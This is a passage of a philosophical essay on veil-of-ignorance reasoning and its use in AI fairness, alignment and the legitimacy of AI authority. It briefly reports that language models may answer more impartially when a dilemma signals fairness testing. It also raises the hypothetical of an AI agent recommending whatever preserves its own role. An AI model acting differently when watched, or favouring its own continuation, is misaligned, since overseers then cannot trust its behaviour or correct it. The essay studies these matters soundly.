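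Better-off people feel the strains of commitment too. A surgeon may find it hard to give up a large gain so that the least advantaged can have a small one, and a slaveholder will find abolition harder still. Rawls can discount the slaveholder's strain because he asks how people would feel if they had grown up under the principle, rather than how those who lose their privileges feel when it is introduced. The surgeon's case is more difficult. The strains of commitment, like the argument from maximin, are a weaker objection to the mixed principle with a guaranteed minimum, because someone who ends up slightly poorer under it could probably keep her word.

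### Bargains with and without an enforcer

The economist Ken Binmore thinks Rawls should have taken the strains of commitment much further. In *Social Contract II* (Binmore, 1988), he set out to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), he argues that the original position leads to a utilitarian agreement if an outside agency enforces it, and to an egalitarian one if nobody does.

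Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, illustrates the problem of enforcement with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam and Eve each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. Behind a veil of ignorance, they would agree to cooperate. But once the veil lifts, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1. Rawls appeals to a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and Harsanyi to a moral commitment. Binmore regards both as wishful thinking and points out that most people who play this game repeatedly for money in laboratories are cheating after ten rounds or so.

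Another of his examples shows how enforcement could change what the parties choose. Adam and Eve want to meet, and have ten places to choose from. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, gives the payoffs, and four of the places matter here:

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain from meeting | Eve's gain from meeting | Average payoff |
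|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 29 |

Suppose first that an outside agency will enforce whatever the agents agree to behind the veil. Each has an even chance of being Adam or Eve and maximises expected utility, so they choose place 8, which has the highest average utility of the ten places. Whoever turns out to be Eve would like to back out, but the agency stops her.

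Without the agency, Eve can object to place 8, where she gains 16 while Adam gains 36. Nobody actually tossed a coin to decide who would be Eve, so she is not bound by the result of a toss and can demand that they go back behind the veil and choose again. Adam would do the same if the agreement favoured Eve. Neither has a motive to reopen the agreement only if it is equally good in both roles, which is true at place 6, where each gains 24.

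Binmore states the two results more generally. Let *x* be a person's payoff under the agreement, *s* her payoff without one, and *w* a "social index", a number that sets the rate at which a society trades one person's gains against another's. Then:

- With enforcement, the parties maximise *x*_A/*w*_A + *x*_E/*w*_E.
- Without enforcement, they choose the efficient agreement at which (*x*_A − *s*_A)/*w*_A = (*x*_E − *s*_E)/*w*_E.

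In the example, both indices are 1. If Eve's index were 2, the egalitarian agreement would move to place 4, where she gains twice as much as Adam. An egalitarian agreement in Binmore's sense can therefore be very unequal. He cites psychological experiments in which people divide gains in proportion to how deserving they think each person is. This behavior fits the second formula better than the first.

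Self-interest alone does not rule out place 8. If Adam and Eve meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement by refusing to cooperate later. The folk theorem of repeated games implies that almost any agreement can then last if both people prefer it to having none and care enough about the future. That includes place 8, since Eve still gains 16 from it. To rule it out, the argument must also assume that either person can restart the choice at any time. Binmore defends this assumption by saying that, without an enforcer, both the outcome and the procedure for choosing it must be self-policing. But if reopening an agreement wastes time or annoys everyone, Eve may not reopen one that is only moderately unequal.

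Binmore thinks people acquired the habit of reasoning this way from sharing food. A vampire bat that goes without blood for about sixty hours is likely to die, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate that has helped it before. Early human foragers could insure one another in the same way, with a successful hunter giving up some meat today because he might come home with nothing tomorrow. Adam has no such reason to make sacrifices for Eve, because he will never become Eve. Binmore guesses that evolution extended the habit of insuring one's own future self to cover other people.

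Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, accepts that utilitarianism is right for an all-powerful and benevolent government, which could serve as the missing enforcer. But the officials of a real state have interests of their own, and somebody has to police them too. He gives the example of the Soviet constitution, which promised every citizen equality before the law. This is a good reason to be wary of designing a rule on the assumption that someone will make Rosa comply.

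It is less clear that Binmore's egalitarian agreement has any moral authority. He expects social indices to change over time until the fair result matches what Adam and Eve would get by bargaining face to face, knowing who they are. In the example, that result is place 7, which gives Adam more than place 6 does. Matthew's power to play his trumpet all night would eventually affect what people in his building considered a fair rota, although the point of the veil was to exclude that power. Binmore also says that our sense of fairness evolved for small matters, such as who goes through a door first, rather than for organising states. Ślepowroński argues that the theory could therefore undermine the egalitarian policies that Binmore hopes to support. At most, the theory predicts which agreements people will keep, and people may keep an unjust agreement because they are too weak to get a better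 one.

### A fair chance

Rosa might complain less if the farmers had drawn lots. Suppose each farm has its own sluice and the farmers pick one at random to open when the river rises. One farm still loses £200,000 and the other 99 lose nothing. A party behind the veil would see this as no better than always flooding Rosa's farm, since the party's own chance of being flooded is one in a hundred either way. But it makes an enormous difference to Rosa, whose chance of being flooded falls from certainty to one in a hundred.

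In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's view that society should rank risky policies by expected utility. Suppose it would be equally bad for Rosa or her neighbour to lose a farm. Expected utility then implies that tossing a coin to decide who loses one is exactly as bad as choosing Rosa outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both a "fair shake". He accepted ranking by expected utility for one person's choices, but not for choices that distribute chances among several people.

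Harsanyi replied that someone who chooses for others should meet higher standards of rationality than someone choosing for herself. His defenders can also redescribe the outcomes to include how they came about. Losing a farm after a fair draw may be less bad than losing it because the neighbours picked on you, and if so, a party who maximises expected utility will prefer the draw. The theory can then account for her preference, but only because someone has already judged the draw fairer, independently of the veil, and included that judgement in the utilities.

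Simon Grant and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, trace the disagreement to the difference between "accidents of birth" and "life chances". Not knowing whether one will be Rosa is uncertainty about an accident of birth, whereas a draw among the farmers gives Rosa herself a life chance. Harsanyi's observer treats the two kinds of risk alike, but an observer who prefers life chances can favour the draw while still choosing from behind the veil.

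A draw also changes what people can say afterwards. In an example from the economist Mark Machina (1989), a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother said she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat. She can answer that he has had his chance. Rosa's neighbours could give her the same answer after a real draw, but not if the draw was only imagined.

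### Objections from people who know their positions

Scanlon drops the veil, so the people in his theory know who they are. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Matthew still cannot get his way by threatening to play all night, because everyone is looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject, and a threat has no bearing on whether rejecting a principle is reasonable.

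Scanlon also criticised the step from "everyone could accept this" to "someone who did not know her position would choose this". Someone who does not know her position can accept a terrible outcome for Rosa because she probably will not turn out to be Rosa. But Rosa, who knows she will suffer that outcome, may still have a reasonable objection to it.

Scanlon tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives. Rosa objects to the unshared loss because it costs her £200,000, and her neighbours object to sharing because it costs each of them £2,000. She can therefore reasonably reject the unshared rule. If the farmers could not compensate her, her £200,000 loss would still outweigh the £10,000 that any one neighbour would lose with the sluice shut. The neighbours would lose £990,000 between them, but Scanlon does not add up their losses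 because no single person would bear the total.

Scanlon's own example is Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match and getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they must do so, however many people are watching. With enough viewers, a party behind Harsanyi's veil would let the match continue, because she would almost certainly turn out to be a viewer and could accept a tiny risk of being Jones.

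Scanlon seems right about Jones, but refusing to add up losses is awkward when the losses are similar. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, all six have the same objection to being left to drown. Scanlon argues that each extra person must make some difference, which breaks the tie in favour of the five. Critics doubt that he can say this without adding up their losses. His theory also relies heavily on the word "reasonably", and no calculation will settle what is reasonable. Rosa's neighbours, for example, might think it unreasonable of her to let 99 farms flood.

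### Before and after the harm

Anyone using Scanlon's approach has to decide how strong a person's objection to a risk is, a question that the veil avoids. An *ex ante* view discounts the objection by the probability of harm, while an *ex post* view counts the harm in full if somebody will suffer it.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk*, Johann Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Factories can make only one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a damaged leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die. On the *ex ante* view, the risky vaccine is justifiable to everyone if it is the better gamble for each child. On the *ex post* view, each child who dies has a far stronger objection than anyone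 has to a damaged leg, so the factories should make the safe vaccine.

Frick defends the *ex ante* view for cases like this. A parent who cared only about her own child might well choose the risky vaccine, and it would be strange for a government to refuse it to a million children for their own protection. The *ex post* view also seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Planes occasionally crash onto houses, and the death of someone at home is a worse harm than never being able to fly. In his 1998 book, Scanlon argued that the improbability of harm affects how much care people have to take, but he did not reduce objections in proportion to risk. His view may permit flying with good maintenance, but its implications for the vaccines are less clear.

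The *ex ante* view also has trouble with cases where a minister could find out who will die. Suppose a blood test could identify the 1,000 children whom the risky vaccine would fail to save. If she had their names, the view would require her to choose the safe vaccine, because those children would face certain death under the risky one. If she never ordered the test, the view would let her choose the risky vaccine, and the same children would die. It is hard to believe that she can improve her justification to them by not finding out who they are. A defender of the view can say that the minister must order the test if it is available, but then has to explain why the children's fate matters so much more when somebody could discover it.

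People on both sides of this dispute reject Harsanyi's treatment of Rosa. In the vaccine case, nobody knows which children will die, and each parent has a reason to take the gamble for her own child, but everyone in the valley knows which farm the sluice will flood. A designer who hides this from the parties is like a minister who has read the test results and then asks what she would do if she had not read them.

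### Paying after the coin has landed

Rosa's problem resembles a one-person puzzle in decision theory called the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A stranger who predicts people's choices very reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays you 10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him 100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the arrangement and asks you for the 100.

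Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = **4,950**,

while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs 100. An updateless chooser picks the policy that looked best before her evidence arrived and follows it whatever she then learns, so she pays. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in 2009.

There is a good case for paying. Anyone who heard about the offer before the coin toss would sign a contract to pay on tails, and an updateless chooser gets the same benefit without the contract. Over 100 such offers, she could expect to end up 495,000 richer than someone who always refused. It also seems odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend a policy and then forbid people to carry it out when all that has changed is that the coin landed tails, which the policy allowed for.

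Someone who refuses can grant all of this. She wishes she had been the sort of person who pays, because the coin might have landed heads. But it landed tails, and handing over 100 now will gain her nothing. A disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is a mistake, just as a reputation for revenge may deter attackers although taking revenge does no good. If she expects more offers or has made a promise, she has an ordinary reason to pay, but otherwise paying would mean ignoring what she knows about the coin.

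An updateless chooser must also decide how much of what she knows to ignore. If the stranger tossed his coin before she was born, she never expected to gain 4,950. She can imagine a standpoint from which the toss was still open, but she can also imagine others, including one from which she was just as likely to meet a stranger who rewards people for refusing. The designer of a veil of ignorance has the same problem in deciding how much to hide from the choosers.

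Rosa's neighbours might compare the veil to a coin that landed tails, but with the sluice fixed above her land, the comparison fails for two reasons. First, there was no toss, so she never had a chance of owning a different farm. Second, the person who pays in the mugging is the one who would have received the winnings, whereas the savings in the valley go to 99 other people. The comparison would be quite good if floods destroyed a different farm each time, since she would lose once and gain in many other years. A policy that is worth 4,950 to one person before a toss may be a sensible gamble with her own money, but it does not follow that one person should bear a loss because other people gain more.

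In another respect, Rosa has a better reason to comply than the person who loses the toss. The 10,000 exists only in a world where the coin landed heads, but her neighbours' farms are real, and opening the sluice will save them. Her neighbours can ask her to open it for their sake, and she can ask each of them for £2,000.

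## Can principles chosen behind a veil make the power of AI systems legitimate?

Suppose the farmers on Rosa's river let an AI system decide when to open the sluice. The system needs a principle, such as keeping the total damage low or protecting whoever would lose most. An engineer could choose one by imagining that she might own any of the 100 farms. Even if she chooses well, the farmers can ask what gives her or her company the right to choose it for them.

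### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, wants AI systems to follow principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons. He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into their machines. Any theory we now have is probably wrong somewhere, and even a developer who had found the truth could not prove it to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about value. If she built her theory into a powerful technology, she would be imposing it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

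A developer cannot avoid this problem by having a system learn values from human behaviour. People sometimes behave badly, and someone still has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. The training method may also favour some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel points out that this resembles utilitarianism much more than a theory of rights, so the parties might choose a principle that engineers do not know how to build into a system.

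One way to find acceptable principles is to look for values most people already share, such as those in the doctrine of human rights. Gabriel thinks this is promising, but notes that people agree more about rights against violence than about rights to healthcare or education. He is more doubtful about the ethical codes organisations have written for AI. A survey of 84 such documents found that they tended to use the same words, such as "fairness" and "transparency", but differed on what those words required. Companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

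Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind a veil that hid their social position and moral beliefs. He expects they would want AI to be safe and would forbid uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose.

The first two principles hardly need a veil, since even someone who knows she is a billionaire has reason to forbid a use that benefits nobody. The last principle does need one, but it brings back the dispute about how cautious the parties should be. Gabriel also expects the parties to choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that allocates public services. They therefore have to know what kind of AI the principles are for, and he admits that nobody yet knows what kinds there will be.

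### AI in the main institutions of society

Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, which he called its "basic structure". In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems now belong to this structure. Courts use them to assess defendants for bail and parole, lenders use them to price loans, and governments use them to decide who gets welfare.

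He gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to such systems. The first is that these systems affect how small decisions add up over time. For example, a credit-scoring system that labels someone a risk makes her loan more expensive, which makes her more likely to default. The second is that they deeply affect people's lives, as when a system ends someone's food subsidy.

Gabriel draws several demands from Rawls. A company cannot justify a system that serves a public function by appealing to its private goals. Developers should test such systems and explain in ordinary language how they perform. The basic liberties may now have to include protection against invasive surveillance. Under the difference principle, a system should make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would.

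That last demand is strict. Suppose a welfare office's present methods leave its worst-off claimants with 10 units of income. One AI system would give them 12, and another would give them 15 by giving less to better-off claimants. The first system improves on present practice but fails Gabriel's standard because the second is available.

Gabriel may be right that a system that falls short risks being part of a practice that is "not fully legitimate", but meeting the standard does not show that a practice is legitimate. If Simmons is right about states, even the best possible welfare system would have no authority over citizens of a country whose government had not adopted it.

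Gabriel's later work puts more weight on how people arrive at principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoffrey Keeling discuss two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance and that the usual justifications for them are the wrong kind. They think AI should follow principles that result from fair processes. If people really take part in such a process, Dworkin's objection to imagined agreements does not apply.

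### Scoring a decision system from behind a veil

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, turn the thought experiment into a way of training automated decision systems. The engineer imagines that she has an equal chance of being any of the people the system will judge. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She gives each person a benefit, *b*, which depends on what the system predicts about that person and on what is actually true.
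2. She converts each benefit into a utility, *b*^α. If α is between 0 and 1, additional benefit matters less to someone who already has a lot. A lower α represents more caution.
3. She averages these utilities to get the system's score.
4. She trains the most accurate system she can whose score is at least τ, a minimum that she sets.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the idea with four systems that affect five people. The scores here use α = ½:

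| System | Benefits | Average benefit | Score | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.78 |

Four of the five people do better under D than under A, and the fifth loses only 0.02. Someone who cares only about equality still prefers A, and maximin also ranks A higher because of that 0.02. The score ranks D higher. The family of measures that Heidari and colleagues use also allows negative values of α and approaches maximin as α falls, but with these figures A ranks above D only when α is below about −64. An engineer can therefore be very cautious without following maximin.

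They tested the method on records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. A defendant's benefit was 0 if the system wrongly gave him the unfavourable prediction, 1 if its prediction was correct, and 1.5 if it wrongly gave him the favourable one.

Suppose that half of 100 defendants will reoffend. One system wrongly marks 10 defendants as dangerous and 10 as safe, and scores 0.92. A second wrongly marks 4 as dangerous and 20 as safe, and scores 1.00. If τ is 0.95, the engineer must reject the first system, although it makes 20 errors and the second makes 24. A system that marked everyone as safe would score 1.11, the highest possible score. Heidari and colleagues show that, without the aim of accuracy, giving everyone the favourable prediction always produces the best score.

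This happens because a party might turn out to be any of the defendants but not someone a defendant robs. Heidari and colleagues recognise that releasing a high-risk defendant may benefit him and harm others, but their score includes only the people the system judges. If a party could also turn out to be a potential victim, she would have a self-interested reason to want accurate predictions.

In the tests, raising τ reduced accuracy, but it also reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the gap in error rates between racial groups, even though the method didn't use anyone's race. Part of the reason is that more people got the favourable prediction, and if everyone gets it, nobody can wrongly get an unfavourable one.

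### When impartiality requires different treatment

Many computer scientists define fairness statistically. One such definition, equalised odds, requires that people with the same need for treatment, for example, have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. Liang and Lu (2024) show in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* that this requirement can conflict with what people would choose behind the veil.

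In their example, a system must decide whom to treat, knowing only which of two groups each patient belongs to. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 80 in the first and 20 in the second need treatment. If wrongly treating someone is as bad as wrongly leaving them untreated, a party behind the veil will want the system to treat everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It then makes the right decision for 80 people in each group. This violates equalised odds, because the system treats every sick person in one group and none in the other. To comply, it must treat both groups at the same rate, which makes it right only half the time on average.

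The party's choice leaves the 20 sick people in the second group with no chance of treatment. It also depends on the assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad. If leaving a sick person untreated is more than four times as bad as treating a healthy one, the party will want the system to treat everyone, which satisfies equalised odds. Liang and Lu prove more generally that for any designer who follows the veil and any who follows one of the standard statistical rules, there is some population in which the two choose differently.

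The party in this example wanted the system to use group membership. She did not know her own group when she chose the rule, so she could not have chosen it to favour herself. Deleting everyone's race or sex from the data is therefore different from applying the veil of ignorance, though an engineer who does so may think she is copying it.

### Training for the worst-served group

Some training methods follow Rawls more closely by focusing on the group that a system serves worst. Suppose a program transcribes speech for a population in which 90 per cent of people speak one dialect and 10 per cent another. One version gets 4 per cent of words wrong in the first dialect and 20 per cent in the second, so its average error is 5.6 per cent. Another gets 6 and 9 per cent wrong, for an average of 6.3 per cent. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it would select the first version. Group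 distributionally robust optimisation would select the second. During training, it gives more weight to errors on whichever group has the highest error rate, so those errors change the program more.

Engineers have applied the same idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train these models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If most raters like short answers and a minority needs long ones, a model trained on the average rating will tend to give short answers. A method called MaxMin-RLHF instead estimates what different groups of raters prefer and trains the model to satisfy the least satisfied group as well as possible.

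*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) applies maximin to simulated agents that learn norms by interacting. Each agent has a module that assesses how its behaviour affects whoever is worst off. Societies of these agents were fairer and had higher welfare than societies without the module. The result is encouraging, but in a simulation the programmer can define exactly how well off everyone is.

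Outside a simulation, an engineer has to decide how to measure this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains an early proposal for an AI system that maximises the lowest utility any human assigns to the course of events. It warns that a system that helped only the least contented might not be politically realistic. Such a system might also be unjust, since it would spend its efforts finding plovers' eggs for the discontented man in Arrow's example.

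The engineer also has to divide people into groups. An error rate of 9 per cent for the minority dialect could be the average of 2 per cent for its speakers in towns and 16 per cent for an equal number in villages. If her data do not distinguish towns from villages, her method cannot help the villagers.

The parties could choose "help the worst-served group" without knowing which group that was, but anyone applying the principle has to find out. Gabriel notes that Rawls hides a society's level of technology from the parties, although people need to know it to work out what justice requires in a particular case. The same is true of incomes, illnesses and dialects. The method of Heidari and colleagues doesn't need group labels, but it needs accurate information about each person. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, a system that relies on arrest records will overestimate how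 dangerous that group's members are.

Hiding people's identities when a system makes decisions may still be useful. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, found that gender, ethnicity and even the order in which candidates were listed could affect language models' selections. Rozado recommends masking demographic information and monitoring the results for each group. An employer who follows this advice must withhold the information from the system but give it to whoever checks the system's decisions.

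### A language model as the impartial chooser

Real people cannot forget who they are, so perhaps a machine would be better suited to choosing principles behind the veil. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, contrasts Rawls's veil, which seeks impartiality by removing people's knowledge of who they are, with a language model, which accumulates identities by learning from the writings of a huge number of people without being any of them. Neuman calls the model's perspective a "view from everywhere".

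Okin wanted anyone who used the original position to think from everybody's perspective in turn, and a language model may hold more information about those perspectives than any philosopher does. But Neuman recognises that the written record is not a fair sample of humanity. Rich, educated people and institutions write more of it, and accounts of the poor often come from outsiders. Developers then train models to give certain kinds of answer. A model that recommends helping the worst off may therefore be applying a principle, averaging the opinions in its data, repeating the views of professional people, or using language its developer rewarded.

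To tell these apart, Neuman proposes comparing a model's choices under three conditions. In the default condition, the model has no assigned identity. In the situated condition, the researcher assigns it an identity, such as a rich or poor person, an employer or a worker. In the veiled condition, the researcher tells it that it does not know which position it will have. An impartial model's choices should not depend on its assigned identity.

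Neuman would also invent groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about real ones. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest. A model that follows Rawls should favour that group, while one that has only learned which groups usually deserve sympathy will not. Comparing models before and after their final training could show whether developers had instilled the principle. These are good tests, but so far they are only a plan. Neuman announces data comparing human and model judgements in the draft's abstract but reports none in the draft itself.

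### Having no stake and having no bias

Other researchers have completed studies that bear on the proposal. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among people who valued them differently. One of their examples has two people and three goods:

| Allocation | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with one good thrown away | 35 | 35 |
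| Best for the worse-off person | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | 80 | 40 |

People given these problems often choose the allocation that minimises inequality. The models rarely did so when they had to work out an allocation themselves. But when they could pick from a menu, two of the four, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently preferred equality. It is hard to say what principle these models followed, because their choices depended on how the researchers posed the problem.

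Hosseini and Khanna also gave the decision-maker the role of one of the people receiving goods. This changed the answers of all four models but had no statistically significant effect on people's answers. The models had nothing to gain, since they could not use the goods. An impartial chooser needs to be free of bias as well as self-interest, and a language model can reproduce the bias of people who have a stake in the outcome even though it has no stake itself.

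Bias towards groups can arise in a similar way. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight AI agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. Their apparent favouritism depended largely on their losing nothing by it. When the researchers gave agents an invented history in which their group had treated everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed the group favouring outsiders, the agents did so too. This happened with all fifteen models. The agents were imitating the history they saw, so they might well have continued discrimination if it had shown any.

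A model may also appear less biased than it is. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models moral dilemmas that either stated a person's demographic group or left the model to infer it. Leaving the group unstated raised the rate of harmful decisions by 4.4 percentage points, and the difference remained when the models inferred the group correctly. Stating the group may signal that someone is testing for fairness. If so, a researcher who mentions a veil of ignorance may get a more impartial answer than the same model would give in ordinary use.

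*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that the best way to make a model apply a particular standard of fairness was to state it mathematically and leave out the word "fairness". Otherwise the model mixed the standard with its prior notions of fairness. The harvesting experiments may have had a similar problem with human participants.

Different models also reach different conclusions. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models questions based on the veil about income, social mobility and migration. Phi4 leaned towards equality, while gemma3 favoured higher totals or took more risks. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports similar divisions among leading commercial models in a test of 100 ethical scenarios. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break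 a moral duty. Whoever selects the model therefore has some influence over the verdict.

Consulting several copies of one model does not solve this. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that copies made more utilitarian judgements about moral dilemmas when they discussed them in groups of three than when they worked alone. So even though the copies are the same model, one copy apparently cannot stand for the group in the way that one of Rawls's parties can stand for the rest.

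These findings do not rule out an impartial model, and several concern models that developers have since replaced. But a model may also acquire something like a stake in the outcome. Neuman points out that an AI agent with a lasting role in an organisation might recommend whatever helps it keep that role. A veil would then have to hide from the chooser whether it was a human or a machine.

Neuman gives the model only an advisory role. It could look for inconsistencies or suggest whom a policy might harm, but it "cannot legitimate a distribution simply by recommending it". He adds that a government has not consulted a community if it has only asked a model what the community would say.

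### Who writes the principles?

At present, developers write most of the principles themselves. Some publish them in documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. To help its Claude models treat people with different values fairly, the January 2026 version suggests using veils of ignorance, the golden rule, and asking what policy one would want similar agents to follow.

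A model that follows this advice might ask what both sides of a dispute would accept if neither knew which side it was on. Gabriel and Franklin suggest a similar use of impartial deliberation in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, both to find principles and to guide a model's moral reasoning. Reasoning this way may improve the model's answers, but it does not mean that anyone chose the constitution behind a veil. Anthropic's staff knew they worked for Anthropic when they wrote it, and a principle about how much the company may control its models affects them differently from everyone else.

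OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. The company's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. There are good reasons for some such ranking, since a user should not be able to switch off a rule against helping to make weapons. But the ranking gives users no way to change a company rule they think is unfair.

Both companies have asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. The public's principles overlapped with the company's by about half. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than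 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers from its models, compared their views with the Model Spec, and made some changes to it.

The Americans could suggest their own rules, while OpenAI's participants mainly judged answers they were given. OpenAI, however, consulted people in more than one country. Neither exercise hid participants' positions from them, so both were more like Habermas's open discussion or an ordinary opinion poll than Rawls's original position. In both cases the company decided whom to ask, how to combine the answers and which results to adopt.

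A company could add a veil by asking participants to imagine they might be any user, or anyone the model affects. The company would still choose the veil and the options. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel accept that experiments like their harvesting game are not enough, and write that "democratically legitimate avenues are required" as well.

*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, a model's answers do not gain political legitimacy from crowdsourced opinions, training on human feedback, or a constitution for AI. This seems right if legitimacy means a right to settle the question for everyone. The lack of legitimacy matters less if the model only offers an opinion that its user can ignore.

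### Is good content enough?

Someone might say that if the principles are fair, it does not matter who writes them. We don't expect the people who cross a bridge to vote on how much weight it should bear. If an engineer has found the safest design, a vote could only make it worse. The same reasoning applies to much of what AI systems do, such as transcribing speech accurately. A user who dislikes one transcription program can also choose another.

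A defendant cannot choose another court, so when an AI system's predictions help decide whether he goes to prison, he needs to know what gives anyone the right to use it on him. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adopts the philosopher Seth Lazar's term "automatic authorities" for systems that substantially determine what people may know and have, and what their options are. It argues that such systems need legitimacy as well as good objectives, because a system can be useful without being authorised. Its main example is social media, which provoked a political backlash even though people found it useful.

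Sociologists call power legitimate when people accept it, and the backlash shows that people did not fully accept the platforms' power. It does not settle whether the platforms had a right to that power, since people may accept a ruler who has no right to rule or resent a court that has a right to judge them. A developer would therefore need more than satisfied users to justify its power morally.

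*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI has no legitimacy of its own and can only derive it from the people and institutions that use it. If citizens have authorised a welfare office to assess claims, the office may be able to use an AI system to help, within legal limits. If an army that had just seized power used the same system, the system would have no more authority than the army did.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses the idea that AI should follow legal rules, which has the advantage that people have already made those rules through public institutions. But it would be harder to base AI systems' authority on the law if they helped shape the laws that govern them, because they would in effect be writing their own rules without any authority to do so. One response is to limit their part in lawmaking and leave the important decisions to people.

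Participation does not guarantee good principles. A majority may vote for a system that mistreats a minority, and a vote among Americans does not represent users in Kenya. This is the best argument for keeping the veil. Citizens can use it to test a proposal before voting, and a court can use it to ask whether anyone who might belong to the minority would have agreed to the proposal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates rights, which a system must respect whatever its other benefits, from matters where a gain in one respect can offset a loss in another. A constitution could protect such rights from both developers and majorities, and leave the remaining choices to a vote.

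People would still need to be able to challenge decisions even if the principles were perfect. In the example of the 100 defendants, the system with the better score still wrongly marked four people as dangerous. One of them might accept the principle but want to show that the system confused him with his cousin. To do that, he needs to see the evidence against him and appeal to someone who can overrule the system. A party behind the veil, who might be any of the defendants, would also want him to have an appeal, but her hypothetical support doesn't help him unless a real court hears his appeal.

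The farmers could meet, compare principles for the sluice from behind a veil, and vote for one that shares the losses. Rosa could then challenge the system's forecast before the system flooded her land, and the farmers could dismiss the company if it ignored them. This would give the system a much better claim to authority than the engineer's private thought experiment did. But if the company changed the principle in its next update without asking anyone, the farmers would not have voted for the new principle, even if it were just as fair.
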